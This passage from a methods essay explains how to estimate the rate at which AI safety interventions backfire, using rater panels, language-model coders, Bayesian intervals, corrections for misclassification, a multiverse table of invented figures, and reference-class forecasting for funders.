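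Raters should then estimate the chance, from 0% to 100%, that the intervention made things worse, because two people may both answer "worse" when one is 55% sure and the other is 95% sure. They should also say whether their answer would change if faster AI progress were harmless or, alternatively, very harmful. Last, they should say whether the decision was a reasonable bet.

The researcher should test the wording on about ten cases outside the sample and ask raters to explain their answers. If a rater answers "worse" because the team could have done something more useful, the instruction to compare the intervention with doing nothing isn't clear enough.

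### Combining the verdicts

Suppose nine raters from three groups estimate the chance that one intervention did net harm.

| Raters' view of faster AI progress | Estimates | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| Very harmful | 95%, 90%, 85% | 90% |
| Unsure | 45%, 40%, 35% | 40% |
| Harmless | 15%, 10%, 5% | 10% |

A majority vote gives "did not backfire", because six of the nine estimates are below 50%. The average is 47%. If the researcher had invited three more people from the first group instead of the unsure ones, the majority would have voted "backfired" for the same intervention, and the average would have been 63%.

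Majority votes also discard information about confidence. If a panel gives each of 20 interventions a 30% chance of having backfired, a majority vote counts no backfires, while the average estimate implies about six. If the estimates are reasonably accurate, the average gives a count much closer to the truth, though it doesn't identify which interventions backfired.

But an average can hide a split between groups. Respondents to the Summit survey leaned slightly against more resources for misaligned AI overall, though those who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards more resources and those who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer. An average can also give too much weight to a prolific rater. One of Armstrong's nine volunteers judged all 172 statements and so supplied about a third of the assessments. Armstrong therefore also calculated an average that weighted each volunteer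 equally, which made little difference.

The main result should therefore be each group's average estimate, with the overall average and the majority verdict beside it. The researcher can calculate alpha within each group as well as across the whole panel. If agreement is high within groups but low across the panel, the raters probably understand the question the same way and disagree about the world. If agreement is low within groups too, the question or the evidence is probably unclear.

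Discussion can correct factual errors, but it can also make people conform. The Delphi method is designed to allow correction without that pressure. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The traditional aim is consensus, but a variant called the Policy Delphi is used to map disagreement. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues used this variant in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) to study the future of AI regulation in Europe. They invited 203 experts in 2024. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, but only 12 answered both.

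Ojanen and colleagues let new people join in the second round to hear more perspectives, which suited their purpose. In a count of backfires, new raters would make it hard to tell whether votes changed because people changed their minds or because the panel changed. The same raters should answer both rounds, and the researcher should lock their first votes before anyone sees another person's reasons and calculate kappa and alpha from those votes, because agreement after a discussion partly depends on how persuasive people were.

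A second round would be especially useful for mistakes like the one Ngo made about InstructGPT, when he said the plain GPT-3 model had received supervised training. A rater who had relied on that comparison could correct it and vote again. The researcher should publish both rounds so readers can see whether raters changed their verdicts because of new facts or moved towards the majority.

### Language models as coders

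Grading claims in hundreds of documents is slow, and language models could do some of it. *From Lexicons to Large Language Models*, an evaluation of text analysis in social science, describes them as promising because they predict well with less labelled data and specialist skill. There is much less evidence on how well they grade old claims.

The closest test is *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, in which Jonny Spicer of Sage used OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 to repeat part of Arb's work on a newspaper article by Asimov. This produced 15 predictions, compared with Arb's 14. Ten of Arb's predictions had a match, and seven of those received the same score. Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the scores closer to Arb's, so agreement on a new article might have been lower. He expected that adding more examples would raise agreement to about 90%.

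The models were less consistent at finding predictions. GPT-4o extracted between 6 and 17 from the same article on different runs, even with settings meant to make its output repeatable, and o1 extracted between 12 and 17. In a count of backfires, that variation would change the denominator. Both models date from 2024, and today's models are far more capable, so they would probably do better. Anyone who uses one should still run it several times on the same documents and report how much the results vary.

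A newer model is harder to blind, however. Its training data probably include the outcomes of famous interventions and the essays arguing about them, and removing names from a document won't remove that information from the model. A model trained only on text from before November 2022 would have no information about what followed ChatGPT's release, but it would be much weaker. A company's model might also be grading that company's own safety claims, which would be a conflict of interest.

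A sensible approach would be to have models from two or three companies grade every document in the sampling frame, while human coders grade a random sample and every document on which the models disagree. The random sample is essential because the models may all make the same mistake. If alpha between the models and the human coders is below 0.8 on that sample, the human coders should grade the rest too.

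## From a count to a rate, and from a rate to the next decision

Suppose a team does such a count and finds 16 interventions whose own supporters called them "clearly positive" or better. Raters found that 4 backfired and 8 did not, and marked the other 4 "cannot be judged". These figures are invented, as are the other backfire counts below. A funder wants to know what they imply for a new proposal.

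### An interval for 4 in 12

Among the 12 interventions that raters could judge, the backfire rate is 33%. But the funder cares about interventions of this kind in general, including future ones. With only 12 cases, an underlying rate of 20% or 50% could easily produce 33% by luck.

One way to express this uncertainty is to start with a prior, which describes how likely each possible rate seemed before the count, and update it with the results. Under a uniform prior, every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After *x* backfires in *n* cases, the updated belief is a beta distribution with parameters *x* + 1 and *n* − *x* + 1, a formula that the epidemiology consultancy Ausvet gives for its online calculators. Here the parameters are 5 and 9, so the mean is 5/14, or about 36%, which is also the chance that the next case drawn from the same class will backfire. The middle 95% of the distribution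 runs from roughly 14% to 61%.

The mean is a little above 33% because a uniform prior pulls the estimate towards 50%. A researcher who had expected a rate of about 10% might start with parameters of 1 and 9, and would get 5/22, or 23%. With 40 backfires in 120 cases, the two priors would give 34% and 32%, so the choice would hardly matter. When the count is small, the researcher should fix the prior in advance and publish it.

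The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose three of the four backfires belong to one family, such as papers on the same method, and three of the cases that didn't backfire belong to another. The other six cases are unrelated. If members of a family always share the same fate, one bad idea added three backfires at once. The 12 cases then contain only as much information as this number of independent ones:

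12² / (3² + 3² + 6 × 1²) = 144/24 = 6

Two backfires in six cases is still 33%, but the 95% interval now runs from about 10% to 71%. If members of a family tend to have the same outcome but don't always, the right interval is somewhere between this one and the earlier one.

Resampling can handle less tidy cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimates how often pairs taken from different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. Pairs from one paper are related, so the method draws 82 whole papers at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the estimate. It does this 10,000 times, and the spread of the results gives the interval. A researcher counting backfires could draw whole families the same way, although with only eight families (counting each unrelated case as its own family) the interval would be rough.

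Even a careful interval of this kind is too narrow. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman point out in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* that the textbook standard error for a proportion is at best a lower bound on the real error, because it ignores, among other things, missing answers and misclassification. Both problems affect a count of backfires.

### The four cases nobody could judge

The rate is 8 in 16, or 50%, if all four unjudged interventions backfired, and 4 in 16, or 25%, if none did. As long as the other 12 verdicts are right, the rate among these 16 must lie in that range. The 95% interval is about 10% to 50% for 4 in 16 and 28% to 72% for 8 in 16, so a funder who wants to allow for both chance and missing verdicts has a range of 10% to 72%.

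Leaving out the unjudged cases gives a single figure of 33%, but assumes that they backfired as often as the rest. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, shows a way to relax that assumption. In a survey of 244 pregnant people in East Africa, 19 refused an HIV test, and these 19 were younger and more educated on average. Edwards and colleagues gave extra weight to tested participants who resembled those who refused, which raised the share testing positive only from 5.3% to 5.4%.

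Similarly, if most of the unjudged interventions were policies, a researcher could give extra weight to the policies that raters did judge. This works only if judged and unjudged policies backfired equally often. That is doubtful in AI safety, because harmful cases may be harder to judge than helpful ones. The researcher should publish the full range of 25% to 50% next to any weighted figure.

### Correcting for raters' mistakes

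Raters will miss some backfires and record others that never happened. Their sensitivity is the share of real backfires they identify, and their specificity is the share of interventions that didn't backfire that they classify correctly.

Suppose raters correctly classify 80% of the interventions that backfired and 80% of those that didn't. In a class of 60 interventions where 10 backfired, they would identify 8 of the 10 and wrongly flag 10 of the other 50. They would report 18 backfires, or 30%, when the true rate is about 17%. Most of the reported backfires would be false alarms.

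The Rogan-Gladen formula, named after the two people who proposed it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), works backwards from the reported rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.30 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.10/0.60, or about 17%. With the same error rates, the 33% in the 12-case dataset falls to 22%. The correction also widens the interval, moving the upper end from 61% to 69% and the lower end from 14% to −10%, which is impossible and has to be read as zero. Raters who wrongly flag 20% of harmless cases would report a 20% rate even if nothing had backfired, so we can't rule out a true rate near zero.

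The rarer backfires are, the more false alarms inflate the reported rate. If 20 of 1,000 interventions backfired, the same raters would identify 16 of them and wrongly flag 196 others, reporting a rate of 21%. If none had backfired, they would report 20%, a difference of less than one case in a sample of 60.

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, faced an extreme version of this problem. They searched 5,018,079 Texas police reports on car crashes for mentions of a pregnant person, and estimated that 5,467 contained one. A method that wrongly flagged one report in a thousand would have produced about 5,000 false alarms and nearly doubled the count. They used a keyword search to find 6,840 candidates, had an AI model read those, and compared a sample of its answers with the judgements of people who hadn't seen the model's answers. They also had the model read 499,306 of the remaining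 reports to estimate how many the search had missed.

Researchers counting backfires could likewise send every flagged case to a second panel. If the two panels' errors were independent, requiring both to agree would cut false alarms from 196 to about 39 and real backfires identified from 16 to 13. The errors probably won't be independent, though, because both panels will have read the same critical essays.

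The bigger difficulty is finding out how often raters are wrong. Edwards and colleagues consider the lack of good information on sensitivity and specificity perhaps the largest barrier to using the formula. In their HIV example, correcting for test errors cut the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%. But the specificity estimate came from a separate study with only 32 people who didn't have HIV, one of whom tested positive. If none had tested positive, the corrected prevalence would have been 5.7%, and if two had, it would have been negative.

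Researchers could estimate raters' error rates from their answers on medical test cases, though raters may do better on those cases than on AI safety ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* similarly takes its error rates from comparisons involving AI reviewers and assumes they also apply to pairs of human reviewers, an assumption it calls plausible but untested. If the raters are language models, researchers can use the same formula, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, but they still need a set of cases with known correct answers.

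Without such a set, a researcher can try several error rates. If the observed rate is 30% and the sensitivity is 80%, the implied true rate is 0% at a specificity of 70% and 29% at a specificity of 90%.

### Sixteen rates from one dataset

The researcher also had to choose definitions, and could reasonably have chosen others. This example uses the 12 judged interventions without the correction for rater error. Their own supporters called five of them "robustly positive", and a major funder vouched for six. The three backfires in the same family were clear to most raters. For the fourth, more than half but fewer than two-thirds of the raters answered "worse".

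The table gives the rate for every combination of two claim grades, two holders, two units and two thresholds for a verdict.

| Claim and holder | Interventions, over half of raters | Interventions, at least two-thirds | Families, over half of raters | Families, at least two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own supporters, "clearly positive" or better | 4/12 (33%) | 3/12 (25%) | 2/8 (25%) | 1/8 (13%) |
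| Own supporters, "robustly positive" | 3/5 (60%) | 2/5 (40%) | 2/4 (50%) | 1/4 (25%) |
| Major funder, "clearly positive" or better | 2/6 (33%) | 1/6 (17%) | 2/5 (40%) | 1/5 (20%) |
| Major funder, "robustly positive" | 2/3 (67%) | 1/3 (33%) | 2/3 (67%) | 1/3 (33%) |

A multiverse analysis calculates a result for every defensible combination of choices. A specification curve displays these results from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one.

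Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, tried this on a finding that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people. Critics and defenders of the finding had been arguing about which analysis was valid. Simonsohn and colleagues identified 1,728 reasonable ways to analyse the data. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 more for a feminine name, and only 37 analyses gave a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction. Even when they kept the original study's main choices, changing almost any arbitrary detail made the result non-significant.

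For the invented dataset, the main finding is the range from 13% to 67%. A researcher who published only one cell could truthfully report either that one in eight safe bets backfired or that two in three did, depending on the cell. If all 16 cells had fallen between 25% and 35%, the funder could have stopped worrying about definitions.

In the table, moving from "clearly positive" to "robustly positive" raises the rate in all eight comparisons, and requiring two-thirds of raters lowers it in all eight. Changing the holder or the unit has a less consistent effect. More work on grading claims and settling verdicts would therefore narrow the range more than further argument about families would.

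Some cells deserve less trust than others. Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, advise checking whole combinations of choices, because choices that are defensible separately can give unstable results together. The bottom row is an example, since only three cases meet both of its conditions. Short and colleagues also distinguish defensible choices from equivalent ones, which can replace each other without changing the question. The two holders in the table are both defensible but not equivalent, because one concerns how often people misjudge their own projects and the other how often a funder misjudges other people's. Rohrer and colleagues warn that mixing different questions exaggerates the uncertainty about each, so the funder should read the top two rows separately from the bottom two.

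Treating the most common rate as the most likely would also be a mistake. A rate of 33% appears in four of the 16 cells, more than any other rate, but all four draw on the same 12 interventions, and the best analysis could be in a different cell. Researchers can also disagree about which analyses to include. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams that ran specification curves on the same datasets about teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. One team concluded that any link was small, and the other found a substantial negative link between social media use and well-being among girls.

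### From past cases to a new proposal

Someone who wants to apply the rate to a new proposal might argue as follows:

1. A share *p* of past interventions that supporters presented as robustly positive backfired.
2. Supporters present this proposal in the same way.
3. So its chance of backfiring is about *p*.

The best argument for reasoning like this comes from research on planning. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that decision-makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect statistics on past cases. They called this the inside view, because it bases predictions on the plan itself. The outside view ignores the plan's details and bases predictions on how similar projects turned out.

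*Beware the 'inside view'* describes a textbook that Kahneman helped write in Israel in the 1970s. His team expected to finish in about two years. He asked Seymour Fox, a curriculum expert on the team, how similar teams had done. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he gave his own optimistic estimate. The book took eight more years, and nobody ever used it. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and doesn't treat it as evidence for the outside view. He thinks the method is sound because a well-chosen reference class gives a rough idea of what to expect and may show that the inside view is far off.

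Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, sets out three steps: choose a class of similar past projects, find the distribution of their outcomes, and compare the new project with that distribution. He recommends it partly because it bypasses both honest optimism and the deliberate exaggeration that planners may use to win approval. Grant applicants have the same incentive to exaggerate.

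Each step of the argument about the new proposal can fail, however.

The first premise depends on the share *p*, which has several possible values in the invented dataset. For supporters' own claims of robustness, the values in the table range from 25% to 60%, based on five interventions.

Two proposals can both use the word "robust" while making claims of different strength, so coders should grade the new proposal by the same rules as the old ones. The reference class also contains only interventions that somebody carried out. A proposal that three other funders have already rejected may be worse than the interventions in the class, however its supporters describe it.

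The old rate applies to a new proposal only if the proposal is like a typical member of the class in every way that matters, and circumstances may have changed. RLHF took about five years to get from video games to ChatGPT. If a safety method can now reach customers in months, critics have less time to find its faults, and the old rate may be too low. The old rate may instead be too high if companies are already racing as fast as they can, because one more useful method may then speed them up less than RLHF did.

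Flyvbjerg's data are a reason to doubt applicants who say that the field has learned from its mistakes. Rail projects cost 44.7% more than forecast on average, and cost forecasts for transport projects did not become more accurate over 70 years, despite better data and models. Learning is even harder in AI safety because people often can't agree on whether a project did harm, whereas transport planners at least find out what a railway cost.

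An applicant who names a specific lesson from past backfires is more convincing than one who only claims to have learned from them. Suppose the three related backfires in the dataset all happened because companies used a method to speed up deployment, and the new proposal gives them nothing they could use that way. The funder could then compare the proposal with the other nine cases, one of which backfired. The estimate would fall from 36% to 18%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 45%. For a fair comparison, the funder must also remove any intervention that companies used in the same way *without* causing harm. Otherwise applicants could explain away every failure, one at a time.

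Kahneman recommends starting from the rate for the class and then adjusting it with information about the specific case. Suppose an outside reviewer looks for ways the proposal could do harm, and that past reviews raised an alarm about 80% of projects that later backfired and 20% of those that did not. If the starting rate is one in three, an alarm raises the chance of a backfire to 67%, and a clean review lowers it to 11%. If the starting rate is 1%, an alarm raises it to only about 4%. A funder therefore needs the past rate to interpret even a careful review.

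### Kokotajlo's objection

In his widely discussed LessWrong post *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo recommended that people stop using the term "outside view". He had once urged people to use the outside view more, but found that the phrase had come to cover trend extrapolation, deference to experts, intuitive corrections for bias and the feeling that an idea sounds too weird. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, and thought the rest drew their credibility from research on a different method.

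Kokotajlo does not object to reference classes, but he wants people to name the method they are using, and to call a comparison an analogy if it rests on few cases or loose similarities. By that standard, "RLHF backfired, so this might too" is an analogy, and an estimate from 12 cases in eight families is not much better. He also rejects the idea that people must rely on the outside view for unprecedented events, since it works best when there is plenty of experience to draw on. Flyvbjerg partly agrees. He thinks the method helps most with projects that are new to an organisation but use familiar technology, and admits that choosing a class is harder for unfamiliar technologies. He also accepts that past cases may fail to predict extreme outcomes, which many people in AI safety worry about most.

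One critical reviewer of Kokotajlo's post replied that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a useful term like "outside view", and that people should ask each other what they mean by it. Another commenter kept using the term to distinguish pattern-based reasoning from reasoning about mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the first reviewer's milder advice very sensible but stood by his own. On either view, a critic who says that "on the outside view, AI safety work backfires" should list the cases behind the claim.

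### What a funder could do with a rate

A rate could change how much evidence a funder asks for. If about a third of similar interventions backfired, an applicant's statement that nobody has found a problem is not enough. The funder could also ask how the intervention would be most likely to cause harm, and what evidence there is against that. According to Flyvbjerg, the British Treasury found that appraisers of large public projects were systematically too optimistic, and told them to adjust their estimates of costs, benefits and duration, preferably using data from past projects. A funder could similarly assume the past backfire rate unless the applicant gives good reasons for a lower one.

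The backfire rate could also help the funder decide how much monitoring to pay for. Suppose a backfire would do 100 units of harm, and a review after one year would prevent half of it. At a backfire rate of 36%, the review prevents 18 units of harm on average. At 1%, it prevents half a unit, which may not justify its cost.

Monitoring is useful only if the funder can act on the results. A lab can end a staged trial, but it can't withdraw a method that other companies have copied. A high backfire rate is therefore a stronger argument against publishing a method at once than against testing it privately first. But delaying publication also allows any harm the method would have prevented in the meantime.

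None of this tells the funder whether to approve the proposal, because a rate contains no information about the size of the harm. Suppose a project does *G* units of good if it works and *L* units of harm if it backfires. Ignoring its cost, it is worth doing on average if:

*L*/*G* < (1 − *p*)/*p*

At a backfire rate of 36%, a project has positive expected value only if its possible harm is less than about 1.8 times its possible benefit. That limit rises to about six times the benefit at 14%, the lower end of the original interval, and falls to just under two-thirds of the benefit at 61%. A project whose possible harm is twice its possible benefit would pass this test at 14% and fail it at 36%.

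The type of intervention with the lower backfire rate can also be the more dangerous choice if its failures do more harm. Suppose 40% of small training courses backfire, doing one unit of harm each, and 5% of new AI companies founded for safety reasons backfire, doing 1,000 units each. The expected harm is 0.4 units per course and 50 units per company.
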